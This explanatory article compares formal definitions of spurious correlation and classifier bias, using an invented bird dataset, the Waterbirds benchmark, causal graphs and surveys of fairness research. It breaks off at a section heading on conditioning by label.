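# Formal Definitions of Spurious Correlation and Bias in Classifiers

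## What are classifiers, attributes and independence?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. In machine learning, engineers build one by fitting an adjustable function to examples whose classes they already know. Researchers often call a classifier biased when its output depends on a feature that should not matter to the task, such as the background behind a bird or the sex of a patient. For example, neural networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens in the scans of different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease (Ye, Zheng et al., *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, 2024).

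Most people would agree that something went wrong there, but they may disagree about what, because "depends on" has several meanings. It may refer to the predictions as a whole, how one patient's prediction would have changed if the attribute had been different, who bears the errors, or what happens when the classifier is used at another hospital. Researchers have defined each of these meanings precisely, and a classifier can meet one definition and fail another. The definitions share a vocabulary from probability theory and the study of cause and effect.

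### From an input to a class

Let X be the input and Y its true class, or label. A classifier f maps X to f(X), a list of probabilities, one per class, that sum to one. With two classes, a single number p is enough, where p is the probability of the class coded as 1. A threshold turns the probabilities into a predicted class, Ŷ. The usual rule is to predict 1 when p exceeds 1/2.

The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning explains why the threshold is one half. Let p be the true probability of class 1 given the input, P(Y = 1 | X = x). If both kinds of mistake have the same loss, no rule makes fewer errors on average than predicting 1 when p is above one half. Unequal losses move the threshold. Suppose a false positive (predicting 1 when the truth is 0) has a loss of 4 and a false negative has a loss of 1. Predicting 1 then has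 an expected loss of 4(1 − p) and predicting 0 has an expected loss of p, so predicting 1 is better only when p is above 0.8.

Thresholding f(X) to get Ŷ discards information. For example, a classifier might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for a gull over the sea and 0.55 for the same gull in a forest. It predicts "waterbird" both times, so the background changes f(X) substantially but doesn't change Ŷ. Whether the classifier depends on the background is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which output we mean.

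The background here is an attribute, A, meaning a property of the example whose influence on the prediction is in question. An attribute need not be a separate entry in the input. Even when it is, deleting it often achieves little, because large inputs contain many faint traces of the same fact. For example, *Classification* cites work that predicted gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy. A learning procedure can pick up such traces without being designed to, because they improve accuracy.

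An attribute is task-irrelevant when someone has judged that it should not influence the prediction for a given task. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of using a film's genre to predict how favourable a review is, which may be reasonable in one application and not in another, so the analyst has to decide. A protected attribute, such as sex or race, is one whose influence people restrict on legal or moral grounds, whether or not it helps prediction.

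### A dataset of 1,000 birds

An invented dataset of 1,000 images lets us compare the definitions by counting. The label Y is the kind of bird, and the attribute A is the background.

| | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Landbirds | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each combination of label and attribute is a group, so there are four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. The two groups of 450 are the majority groups, and the two groups of 50 are the minority groups.

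One classifier, the *bird classifier*, gives the true label of every image a probability of 1. A second, the *background classifier*, ignores the bird and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for any image with water and 0.1 for any image with land. It therefore predicts "waterbird" exactly when there is water, and it is right on 900 of the 1,000 images. Intuitively, the first classifier is unbiased and the second is biased, but the formal definitions differ in how they score the two.

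The example is a simplified version of Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and that researchers were still using in 2026. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, which includes a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. The water scenes show an ocean or natural lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins, mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds.

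Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which left only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. They split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small for accurate measurement. The invented dataset has a milder 90/10 split and equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, whereas landbirds make up roughly three quarters of the training images in Waterbirds.

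The minority groups are necessary because without them, background and label would coincide on every image. The two classifiers would then always pick the same class, and no amount of such data could show which one a network resembles. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) formally requires every value of the attribute to occur, however rarely, with every label, so that P(A = a | Y = y) > 0 for all a and y. According to the paper, when this condition fails, debiasing is generally impossible by any method without further guidance.

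### Why training favours any feature that predicts the label

Training adjusts f to lower its average loss on the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation. The usual loss for one example is −log of the probability that f gives to the true label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

On the bird data, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The background classifier has an average loss of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), about 0.33. So a network that has learned only to tell water from land has removed more than half of the loss. The attribute does not appear in the loss formula, so a gain from the background counts as much as an equal gain from the bird.

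In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trace the effect to how the training data weight the average. In the notation used here, drawing a training example means drawing a background from P(A) and then a label from P(Y | A). If P(Y | A) differs from P(Y), as it does when 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds but only 50% of all birds are, the sampling carries that difference into the objective, and the fitted parameters reflect it.

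This explanation is incomplete, because the bird classifier has a loss of zero, so a network could minimise the loss perfectly without using the background. Networks seem to use the background largely because some features are easier to learn than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). Its experiments used synthetic datasets with two hidden features and measured how far models over-relied on the more available one at the expense of the more predictive one. The paper concludes that this tendency is a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of the blue background behind a boat, which a model can use to reach a low loss more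 easily than it can use the boat itself.

Two theoretical results are consistent with this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of data, that a network learns the unwanted feature faster than the relevant one early in training, so the unwanted feature dominates its output. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a harder target, the exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two parts of the input agree and neither part alone predicts it. When a feature that correlates linearly with the label is added, a number of training examples that would otherwise be enough to learn the exclusive-or no longer is. Both results concern simplified settings, and the first concerns an unwanted feature that is both frequent in the data and stronger than the relevant one. An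 attribute that is rare or hard to extract may well do no harm.

### Marginal and conditional independence

Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Predictions are marginally independent of the attribute, written f(X) ⟂ A, if they have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. They are conditionally independent of the attribute given the label, written f(X) ⟂ A | Y, if this holds among examples with the same true label. In the bird example, the predicted probabilities would have the same distribution for waterbirds on water as for waterbirds on land, and likewise for landbirds.

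Neither marginal nor conditional independence implies the other. For example, suppose 40% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another have a disease. At both hospitals, a test flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so its result is independent of the hospital given whether the patient is sick. But it flags 38% of all patients at the first hospital (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) and 17% at the second, so marginal independence fails. To equalise the two rates, the test would have to miss more sick patients at the first hospital or flag more healthy ones at the second, and either change would break conditional independence.

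If f(X) is independent of A, then the Ŷ obtained by applying any single threshold to f(X) is also independent of A, as *Classification* notes, though using different thresholds for different groups can break this independence. Ŷ can also be independent of A when f(X) is not, as in the earlier gull example with scores of 0.95 and 0.55.

"Correlation" in this literature usually means any departure from independence, which Do and colleagues write as P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y). Pearson's correlation coefficient detects only linear association. For two yes-or-no variables, a coefficient of zero still implies independence, but it may not when one variable is a probability. In the table, the coefficient between bird and background is 0.8. Suppose instead that a classifier gives every land image 0.5, and gives half of the water images 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The averages for land and water are equal, so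 Pearson's coefficient is zero, yet anyone who sees a 0.9 knows that the background was water. Kavak and colleagues reject linear measures for this reason, because neural networks learn highly non-linear representations. Mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, captures every kind of dependence and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Whether a correlation is also *spurious* is a separate question, because the word has competing meanings. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) mentions two of them, "non-causal" and "non-robust".

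### Where the dependence comes from

The four-cell table shows that bird and background are associated, but not why. A causal graph shows why. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Three structures can produce an association between an attribute and a label.

In the first case, the attribute and the label have a common cause, which statisticians call confounding. Veitch and colleagues imagine that people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing. The kind of product then affects both a review's sentiment and the number of readers who vote it helpful, so the two are associated even if neither affects the other. The attribute can also be the common cause itself. In the main example from Kavak and colleagues, age affects both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the look of a brain scan, so a network may predict the disease largely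 from signs of age.

Selection can create an association through the way examples get into the dataset. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 10% of a population, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Among patients with the first condition, 10% have the second. Among patients without the first, all have the second, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. The two conditions are therefore strongly associated among the hospital's patients, even though they are independent in the population. The same can happen with film reviews. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be associated in the data.

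The third structure is mediation, in which the label influences the attribute and the attribute influences the input. For example, a lung disease may lead doctors to insert a tube, which shows up on the X-ray. Mediators are hard to classify because they often carry useful information. Kavak and colleagues treat them as bias by default but let an analyst exempt those that are stable and relevant to the task.

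All three structures could have produced the bird table. Perhaps some photographers work on the coast and others in forests, and the place determines both the bird and the scenery. Perhaps all four combinations were equally common, and a picture editor kept only one in nine of the pictures where the bird and background didn't match. Or perhaps waterbirds go to water. The counts are the same in each case, so a definition that refers to causes needs an assumption that can't be derived from the table.

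The causal direction between label and input also matters. A bird's species affects how it looks in a photograph, so a classifier that identifies the species from the photograph is predicting a cause from its effect, which is called anti-causal prediction. Predicting a review's helpfulness votes from its text is causal prediction, because the text influences the votes.

Causal graphs also define two kinds of "what if" question. One is an intervention, written do(A = a), which sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. This differs from observing the value. Among the images that already have water, 90% show waterbirds. If someone pasted water behind all 1,000 birds, their species would not change, and 50% of the images with water would show waterbirds.

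A counterfactual concerns a single example. Veitch and colleagues write X(a) for the input that would have arisen if the attribute had been a and all else had stayed the same. "All else" has to exclude whatever the attribute affects. If a patient had been of the other sex, for example, their height and muscle mass would probably have differed too, so changing only the sex entry in the medical record does not produce the counterfactual patient. For an ordinary photograph of a gull on a beach, only one of X(water) and X(land) exists. Waterbirds is unusual because anyone with the cut-out bird can create both by pasting it onto each background.

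## What makes a correlation spurious?

Most researchers would call the association between bird and background in the table above spurious, but for different reasons. The reason matters because a definition that covers the background may also cover webbed feet, or may no longer cover the background once someone explains how the photographs came about.

### Association without causation

Karl Pearson used the term "spurious correlation" for a correlation that arithmetic creates. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates it with three human bones. If someone measures the bones and then groups the measurements in threes at random, the lengths in a group are unrelated. But dividing the first two lengths by the third gives two ratios that correlate, with a coefficient of perhaps 0.5, because a short third bone makes both ratios large. Pearson and G. Udny Yule also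 examined other misleading correlations, and *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces how their ideas developed.

Later statisticians gave the word a causal meaning, by which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, so that it arises by chance or from a third variable. *Informativeness and Invariance* cites Herbert Simon (1954) for this sense, and Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, cite Judea Pearl. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Altering the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious. Yet it is as stable as the moon's orbit, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Their example of a chance correlation is one between the moon's phase and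 air pollution, which disappears with a new sample. The causal definition counts both correlations as spurious, although only the chance one would be useless for predicting new data.

In the bird table, the association between bird type and background is spurious if it came from where the photographers worked or from an editor's selection, but genuine if it arose because waterbirds go to water. In all three cases, someone who wants a classifier to recognise a gull in a car park would object to it relying on the background.

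### Definitions that use only the data

Many machine-learning papers leave causes out. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as a pair of a label y and an attribute value a for which

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

If a feature only has to correlate with the label to count as spurious, the definition covers every predictive feature. It includes water in pictures of waterbirds, but also webbed feet and anything else that helps to identify a waterbird. In a finite sample the definition is broader still, since almost any feature will be slightly more common in one class by chance.

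*UNMASK*, a method that searches text datasets for spurious patterns, narrows the definition in two steps. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. A program then keeps the patterns whose association with a label is statistically significant in two separate parts of the data and whose odds ratio is large enough. The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the feature present, divided by the odds with it absent. For water and waterbirds it is 9 ÷ (1/9), or 81. The statistical tests remove chance associations, but they don't distinguish a relevant feature, such as webbed feet, from a spurious one, such as water. That distinction depends on the instruction given to the language model before any probabilities are computed.

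The survey by Ye and colleagues defines a spurious correlation as an association ⟨y, a⟩ between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label, where the same attribute occurs with more than one label. Read literally, this is close to a contradiction, because an attribute associated with a label does predict it in that dataset. "Non-predictive" presumably means something like "not predictive elsewhere" or "not predictive for a good reason", but the definition leaves unclear which of these conditions is meant. Oddly, the requirement of more than one label also excludes the association at its strongest, when every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land.

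Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, propose a numerical criterion instead. They call an attribute spurious if H(Y | A) ≈ 0, where H(Y | A) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known:

H(Y | A) = −E_A [ Σ_y P(Y = y | A) log P(Y = y | A) ].

For the bird table, this uncertainty is about 0.33, which equals the background classifier's average loss because that classifier outputs exactly P(Y | A). Without the background, the uncertainty is 0.69. The background therefore removes about half of the uncertainty and doesn't clearly meet the criterion, whereas a ranger's note of each bird's species would meet it perfectly. Class imbalance causes another problem. If 99% of the images showed landbirds, the uncertainty would be only 0.056 without any attribute, so even a coin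 toss would count as spurious.

Dwivedi and colleagues seem to rely on a different idea in practice. For the task of predicting sex from celebrity photographs, they chose lipstick and heavy makeup as the spurious attributes because both are known to correlate strongly with being female. A face without lipstick could still be either sex, so the conditional entropy may be well above zero.

### Definitions by change

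Perhaps the background is a problem because it will stop predicting the label. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part and comparing the training and deployment distributions. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, so the label depends on the spurious part even given the core part. In deployment, the label is independent of the spurious part given the core part.

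In their own example, they predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem, using numerical features of that problem. Both algorithms only compare candidate solutions to see which is better, so stretching the scale on which solutions are scored, while keeping their order, can't affect how the algorithms search. It does change many of the features, however. A model trained on all the features had an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change had 0.45 on both. The irrelevance of the scale follows from how the algorithms work, whereas few attributes of photographs or patients can be shown to be irrelevant in this way.

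Surprisingly, the definition counts the background as spurious only when the bird's shape leaves the species uncertain. Suppose that fog obscures some birds so badly that their shape fits two species equally well. In training, the background raises the probability of one species to 0.9. If birds and backgrounds are evenly mixed in deployment, the background adds no information there, so it counts as spurious. Now suppose that every bird is clearly visible. The bird alone determines the label, so the background adds nothing even in training, and the definition no longer covers it. Yet a network may still use the background because it is easier to learn. One could repair the definition by letting "core" mean what the network has extracted from the bird, but then the same correlation would be spurious for one network and not for another.

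The kind of change considered also matters. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of computer-generated dog images in which the correlation between breed and background is positive in training and negative in the test. In its easiest version, nearly all bulldogs stand in a desert and nearly all labradors on dirt during training, and the two breeds swap places in the test. When the dog is unclear, the background still helps anyone who knows about the swap to identify the breed, so the condition that Tanaka and colleagues set for deployment fails. In the evenly split Waterbirds test set, by contrast, the correlation is zero.

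A definition that calls a correlation spurious because it changes between distributions must therefore specify the distributions to which a model should generalise. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do this, and point out that if a model had to generalise to every possible distribution, all correlations would be spurious, since each one fails in some distribution. Robustness researchers usually require generalisation only to a stated set of environments.

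### "Purely spurious" associations

Veitch and colleagues return to causes, but ask about the input instead of the label and attribute alone. Let X_A^⊥ be the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. They call the association between label and attribute *purely spurious* if

Y ⟂ X | X_A^⊥, A.

Once we know the attribute and the part of the input it doesn't affect, the rest of the input provides no more information about the label. The affected part helps predict the label only by providing information about the attribute.

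In their product review example, the attribute is sentiment and the label is the number of helpfulness votes. If the two are associated only because the kind of product affects both, the association could be purely spurious. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Sentiment then affects a part of the text that matters for helpfulness, so the association is not purely spurious.

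Waterbirds images come close to meeting the condition because the birds are pasted onto the backgrounds, so changing the background leaves every pixel of the bird unchanged. Natural photographs may not meet it, because water hides a swimming bird's feet. The visibility of the feet then depends on the background, while their shape depends on the species. If the bill and plumage leave some doubt about the species, visible feet help to resolve it even when we already know the background. The association is then no longer purely spurious, and a classifier that ignored everything the background affects would also ignore the feet. This definition separates the two situations better than the others do, but only if we state which parts of an image the background affects.

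### Is every predictive word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much broader view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between the label and a single simple feature, typically the presence of a word, is spurious. With two labels, a dataset is free of such correlations when p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i.

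The word "amazing" in a film review usually accompanies praise, but it can also follow "not" or appear in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader reads the whole sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should exploit the word. They consider it misleading if the aim is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Whether the correlation counts as spurious therefore depends on the goal.

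Spurious correlations can arise from biased data collection. Suppose people write examples from a balanced distribution but discard a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. Among examples with the word, positive ones keep their weight of 1/2 while negative ones fall to (1 − r)/2, so the positive share becomes 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, that is about 56%. Collecting more data the same way makes this excess easier to detect but doesn't remove it. At a strict threshold of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times needs a positive share of 75% to be detected, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%.

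Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They found a very large number of words with detectable correlations. To see whether a model had learned these correlations, they gave it single-word inputs. Its probability for the associated class was, on average, 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones. Single-word inputs are unusual, however, so this is better evidence that the model had learned the associations than that they affect its predictions on full sentences.

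Jacob Eisenstein's reply, *Informativeness and Invariance*, starts from the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise, but they should not be treated the same way. Replacing "pizza" with "film" usually doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein builds a small grammar to separate a word's correlation with sentiment from its effect on sentiment. The grammar generates praise of pizza and criticism of sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and criticism of pizza and praise of sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.8, the proportions match those of the bird table, and 90% of the sentences about pizza are praise. Swapping the food still never changes the true sentiment.

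Conversely, a feature can affect the label without being informative. Suppose that half of the positive sentences have the form "was great" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones have the form "was disappointing" and half "wasn't great". No word on its own predicts the label, but changing any one of them flips it. The grammar is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that being informative and affecting the label are not equivalent. Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that any meaningful definition requires domain knowledge.

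*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing individual words does not remove every spurious correlation. Its example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". If a word's correlation with a label is spurious because context can change what the word implies, then a pair's correlation should count as spurious for the same reason. But balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text in the dataset, would leave nothing for a model to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation is right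 to assume that.

The condition proposed by Gardner and colleagues seems to postpone the question of which correlations are legitimate. They admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and their condition is most useful as a demanding test of understanding, not as a general account of spuriousness.

### Spurious for what purpose?

Bell and Wang studied how researchers use the word "spurious". They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, derived categories from a first batch of 65, and applied them to a final sample of 287. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. The other papers that explained why a correlation was spurious used one or more of four standards.

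| Standard | Correlations a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Those that are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

The exact percentages depend on how the coders read each paper, but coding choices are unlikely to explain why causal definitions are so rare. The standards can also conflict. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so the correlation between mentions of those groups and toxic language is real and stable. A toxicity filter that uses this correlation may generalise well but still flag harmless posts that contain the word "gay". Conversely, people use context to recognise objects, so using the background behind a bird may make a classifier more human-like.

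This dependence on purpose is older than machine learning. According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, whether the ratios are the misleading quantity in the bones example depends on whether the causes being studied act on the ratios or on the measurements themselves.

No formula applied to the joint distribution of X, Y and A can therefore identify the spurious correlations by itself. A formal definition also needs some judgement as an input, such as a named attribute, a causal graph or a set of places where the classifier will be used. Once that judgement is made, there are still facts to find out. For example, after a hospital has decided which scanners it will use, whether a correlation holds on those scanners is a matter of fact. Bell and Wang's suggestion that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" is too strong if it denies this.

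### From correlation to reliance

A spurious correlation is a property of data, and a classifier trained on that data may not use it. Some definitions blur this distinction by including the classifier's behavior. Lynch and colleagues, for example, call a correlated, non-causal feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. It is clearer to use "spurious correlation" for the data and "reliance" for the classifier, because experiments show that the correlation can be present without the reliance.

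Ravuru and Srivastava tested directly whether classifiers rely on such patterns. They took ten patterns that *UNMASK* had found in MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, and trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the data. Another language model then edited examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell significantly, the pattern counted as exploited. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Neither model exploited the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio with its label was 10.01. By comparison, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction in the same dataset.

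They ran the same test on sentiment classification, where words of praise and blame correlate strongly with the label. None of the patterns they could test, five in one dataset and eight in the other, counted as exploited. BERT may still use such words. The edits are meant to preserve the label, so an edited review presumably expresses the same sentiment in other words, and a classifier that responds to sentiment should barely change its answer. The result fits the view that these words are legitimate evidence, though it comes from a single training run per dataset. On the sentence pairs, the edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern.

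In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a correlation and observed that a model came to rely on it. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. In one experiment, the factual questions, for which web search is useful, came with a formatting instruction about where to put the final answer. The researchers then added this instruction to mathematics problems from two test sets, DeepMath and GSM8K, and measured how much more often the model searched the web.

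| Training examples with the cue that were paired with search | Increase in searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Increase on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

At 70%, the cue still predicts the right tool better than chance, so it meets the data-level definition, yet the model's behaviour did not change. The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but each row comes from one training run with one cue, and another cue or a longer run could well move the threshold. The 2.1-point increase at 50%, where the cue carries no information about the tool, gives an idea of the noise.

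Even when the researchers attached programming cues to all the mathematics problems, making the correlation perfect, the model did not learn to run Python on factual questions that carried those cues. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the model had learned each task. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 45% and 50%, so the model had few successful uses of Python to associate with a cue. The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 points for a cue that resembled a web-index label. The competence explanation fits these results, but it is based on only one pair of tasks, which differ in more than how well the model learned them.

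## When do predictions depend on an irrelevant attribute?

A common definition of bias in the classifier itself compares its outputs across the values of the attribute. A classifier is biased with respect to a task-irrelevant attribute A if the distribution of its predicted class probabilities differs between two values of A. With two classes, where f(X) is a single number, this means that

P(f(X) ≤ t | A = a) ≠ P(f(X) ≤ t | A = a′)

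for some number t and some pair of values a and a′. In other words, the marginal independence f(X) ⟂ A fails.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states the condition in this form and measures violations as the distance between the distribution of outputs at one value of the attribute and the distribution of outputs over all examples. The calculation needs only the outputs and the attribute, which is useful for a deployed model because the true labels may arrive months later or never.

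### Probabilities and predicted classes

Consider a third classifier for the 1,000 birds, the *mixed classifier*, which responds mostly to the bird but partly to the background. It gives "waterbird" these probabilities:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Landbirds | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 1/2, the mixed classifier is right on all 1,000 images and predicts the same classes as the bird classifier. But it scores waterbirds 0.35 lower on land than on water, which can change its predictions at other thresholds. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the best threshold for accurate probabilities is 0.8, as calculated earlier. At that threshold, the mixed classifier misses all 50 waterbirds on land and none of the 450 on water.

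In practice, organisations often set thresholds after training, according to *Decision-centric fairness* (2025), for example because they learn only then how many fraud cases their investigators can handle. The usual training loss doesn't involve the threshold. As *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) explains, the loss shapes the probabilities, and the threshold then determines both the classifier that people use and the result of any audit of its decisions. Its experiments applied a fairness method called SAFER at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, SAFER reduced the measured disparity at thresholds from 0.2 upwards, but not at 0.1.

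With two classes, the predicted probabilities are independent of the attribute exactly when the predicted classes are independent of it at every threshold. Write F_a(t) for P(f(X) ≤ t | A = a). At threshold t, the shares of examples with A = a and A = a′ that the classifier puts in class 1 differ by |F_a(t) − F_a′(t)|. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes the area between the two curves as a measure of dependence, which equals the average of this difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For the mixed classifier's waterbirds, the area is 0.35, because the difference between the two backgrounds is 1 at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.95 and 0 at all others.

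### Type I and Type II bias

Many papers nevertheless define bias by the predicted class. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, call dependence between Ŷ and A *Type II bias*. A classifier has it if

sup_{a, a′} |P(Ŷ | A = a) − P(Ŷ | A = a′)| > 0,

where "sup" stands for the largest value over all pairs a and a′. *Type I bias* is uneven performance:

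sup_{a, a′, d} |d(Ŷ, Y | A = a) − d(Ŷ, Y | A = a′)| > 0,

where d ranges over all measures of performance, such as accuracy or the share of true positives that the classifier finds. A face recognition system that fails more often on women than on men has Type I bias. A lending system that approves more loans for one group has Type II bias, however accurate it is. Only Type I bias requires knowledge of the true labels.

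Li and colleagues read 415 papers, found by searching four conferences for titles containing "bias" or "fair" and then following citations. They counted 253 papers on Type I bias, 246 on Type II bias with a labelled attribute, and 38 on Type II bias with an unlabelled or unknown attribute. The Type I and Type II counts overlap. The two biases often go by the same name. "Dataset bias", for example, means uneven performance in some papers and predictions that depend on an irrelevant attribute in others. Some papers on such dependence cite the uneven accuracy of face recognition as motivation, while some papers on face recognition cite work on spurious attributes. Researchers also measure one bias with metrics meant for the other.

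The confusion may be partly historical. According to Li and colleagues, "bias" first described people, and later algorithms, whose decisions depended on protected attributes. Once neural networks were widely used and their accuracy mattered, people began to call unequal accuracy "bias" too. The review illustrates each confusion with examples but doesn't count the affected papers, so it is better evidence that the confusion exists than of how common it is.

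Li and colleagues built two synthetic datasets, each with one useful feature and a binary attribute, to show that each bias can occur without the other. In the first, about 99% of the training examples came from one group, and the best cut-off on the useful feature differed between the groups. The classifier learned the majority's cut-off and ignored the attribute. It was 100% accurate in the majority group and 65% accurate in the minority group, but it predicted the positive class for 33.3% of each group. In the second dataset, nearly all training examples in one group were negative and nearly all in the other were positive. On a balanced test set, the classifier was 86% accurate in both groups, but it predicted the positive class for 35.9% of one group and 64.6% of the other.

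In the first example, only the predicted classes are independent of the attribute. The useful feature is one unit lower in the minority group, so a classifier whose score rises with that feature gives the two groups different distributions of probabilities. In the second example, the classifier is equally accurate on both groups but has different error rates. Half of each group was truly positive, so the published figures imply that it found about 72% of the positives in one group and nearly all of them in the other, where it also wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the negatives. The definition of Type I bias covers every performance measure, so this classifier has Type I bias as well. More generally, when label and attribute are independent in the test data, groups with equal error rates for each label also have equal shares of positive predictions, so Type II bias can't occur without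 some form of Type I bias.

The background classifier behaves the same way. It is right on 450 of the 500 images with each background, so its accuracy is the same on both, but it recognises every waterbird on water and none on land.

Li and colleagues then used Adult, a census dataset in which 11% of the women and 30% of the men earn more than $50,000. When they reduced the number of women or men in a balanced training set, accuracy for that sex fell while accuracy for the other barely changed. Even with equal numbers, the classifier was right on 85% of women and 78% of men, so group size can't be the only cause of uneven performance. For Type II bias, they kept the numbers of women and men equal but made sex predict income in the training set. The stronger this association was, the more the predictions differed between the sexes. The test set seems to overlap with some of the training data.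 Its size implies that it includes all 1,769 high-income women in the dataset, and one of the training sets must also draw on the same women. The overlap may have affected the size of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain why it grew.

A similar experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the attribute. In the most extreme training set, hair colour and sex coincided perfectly, yet the accuracy gap between the sexes in the test was close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the network's predictions may have been arbitrary. The network may instead have learned to recognise sex, which could also explain the small gap, because a network that labels every woman blond and every man not blond is right on half of each sex in a balanced test set.

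### Should the comparison condition on the label?

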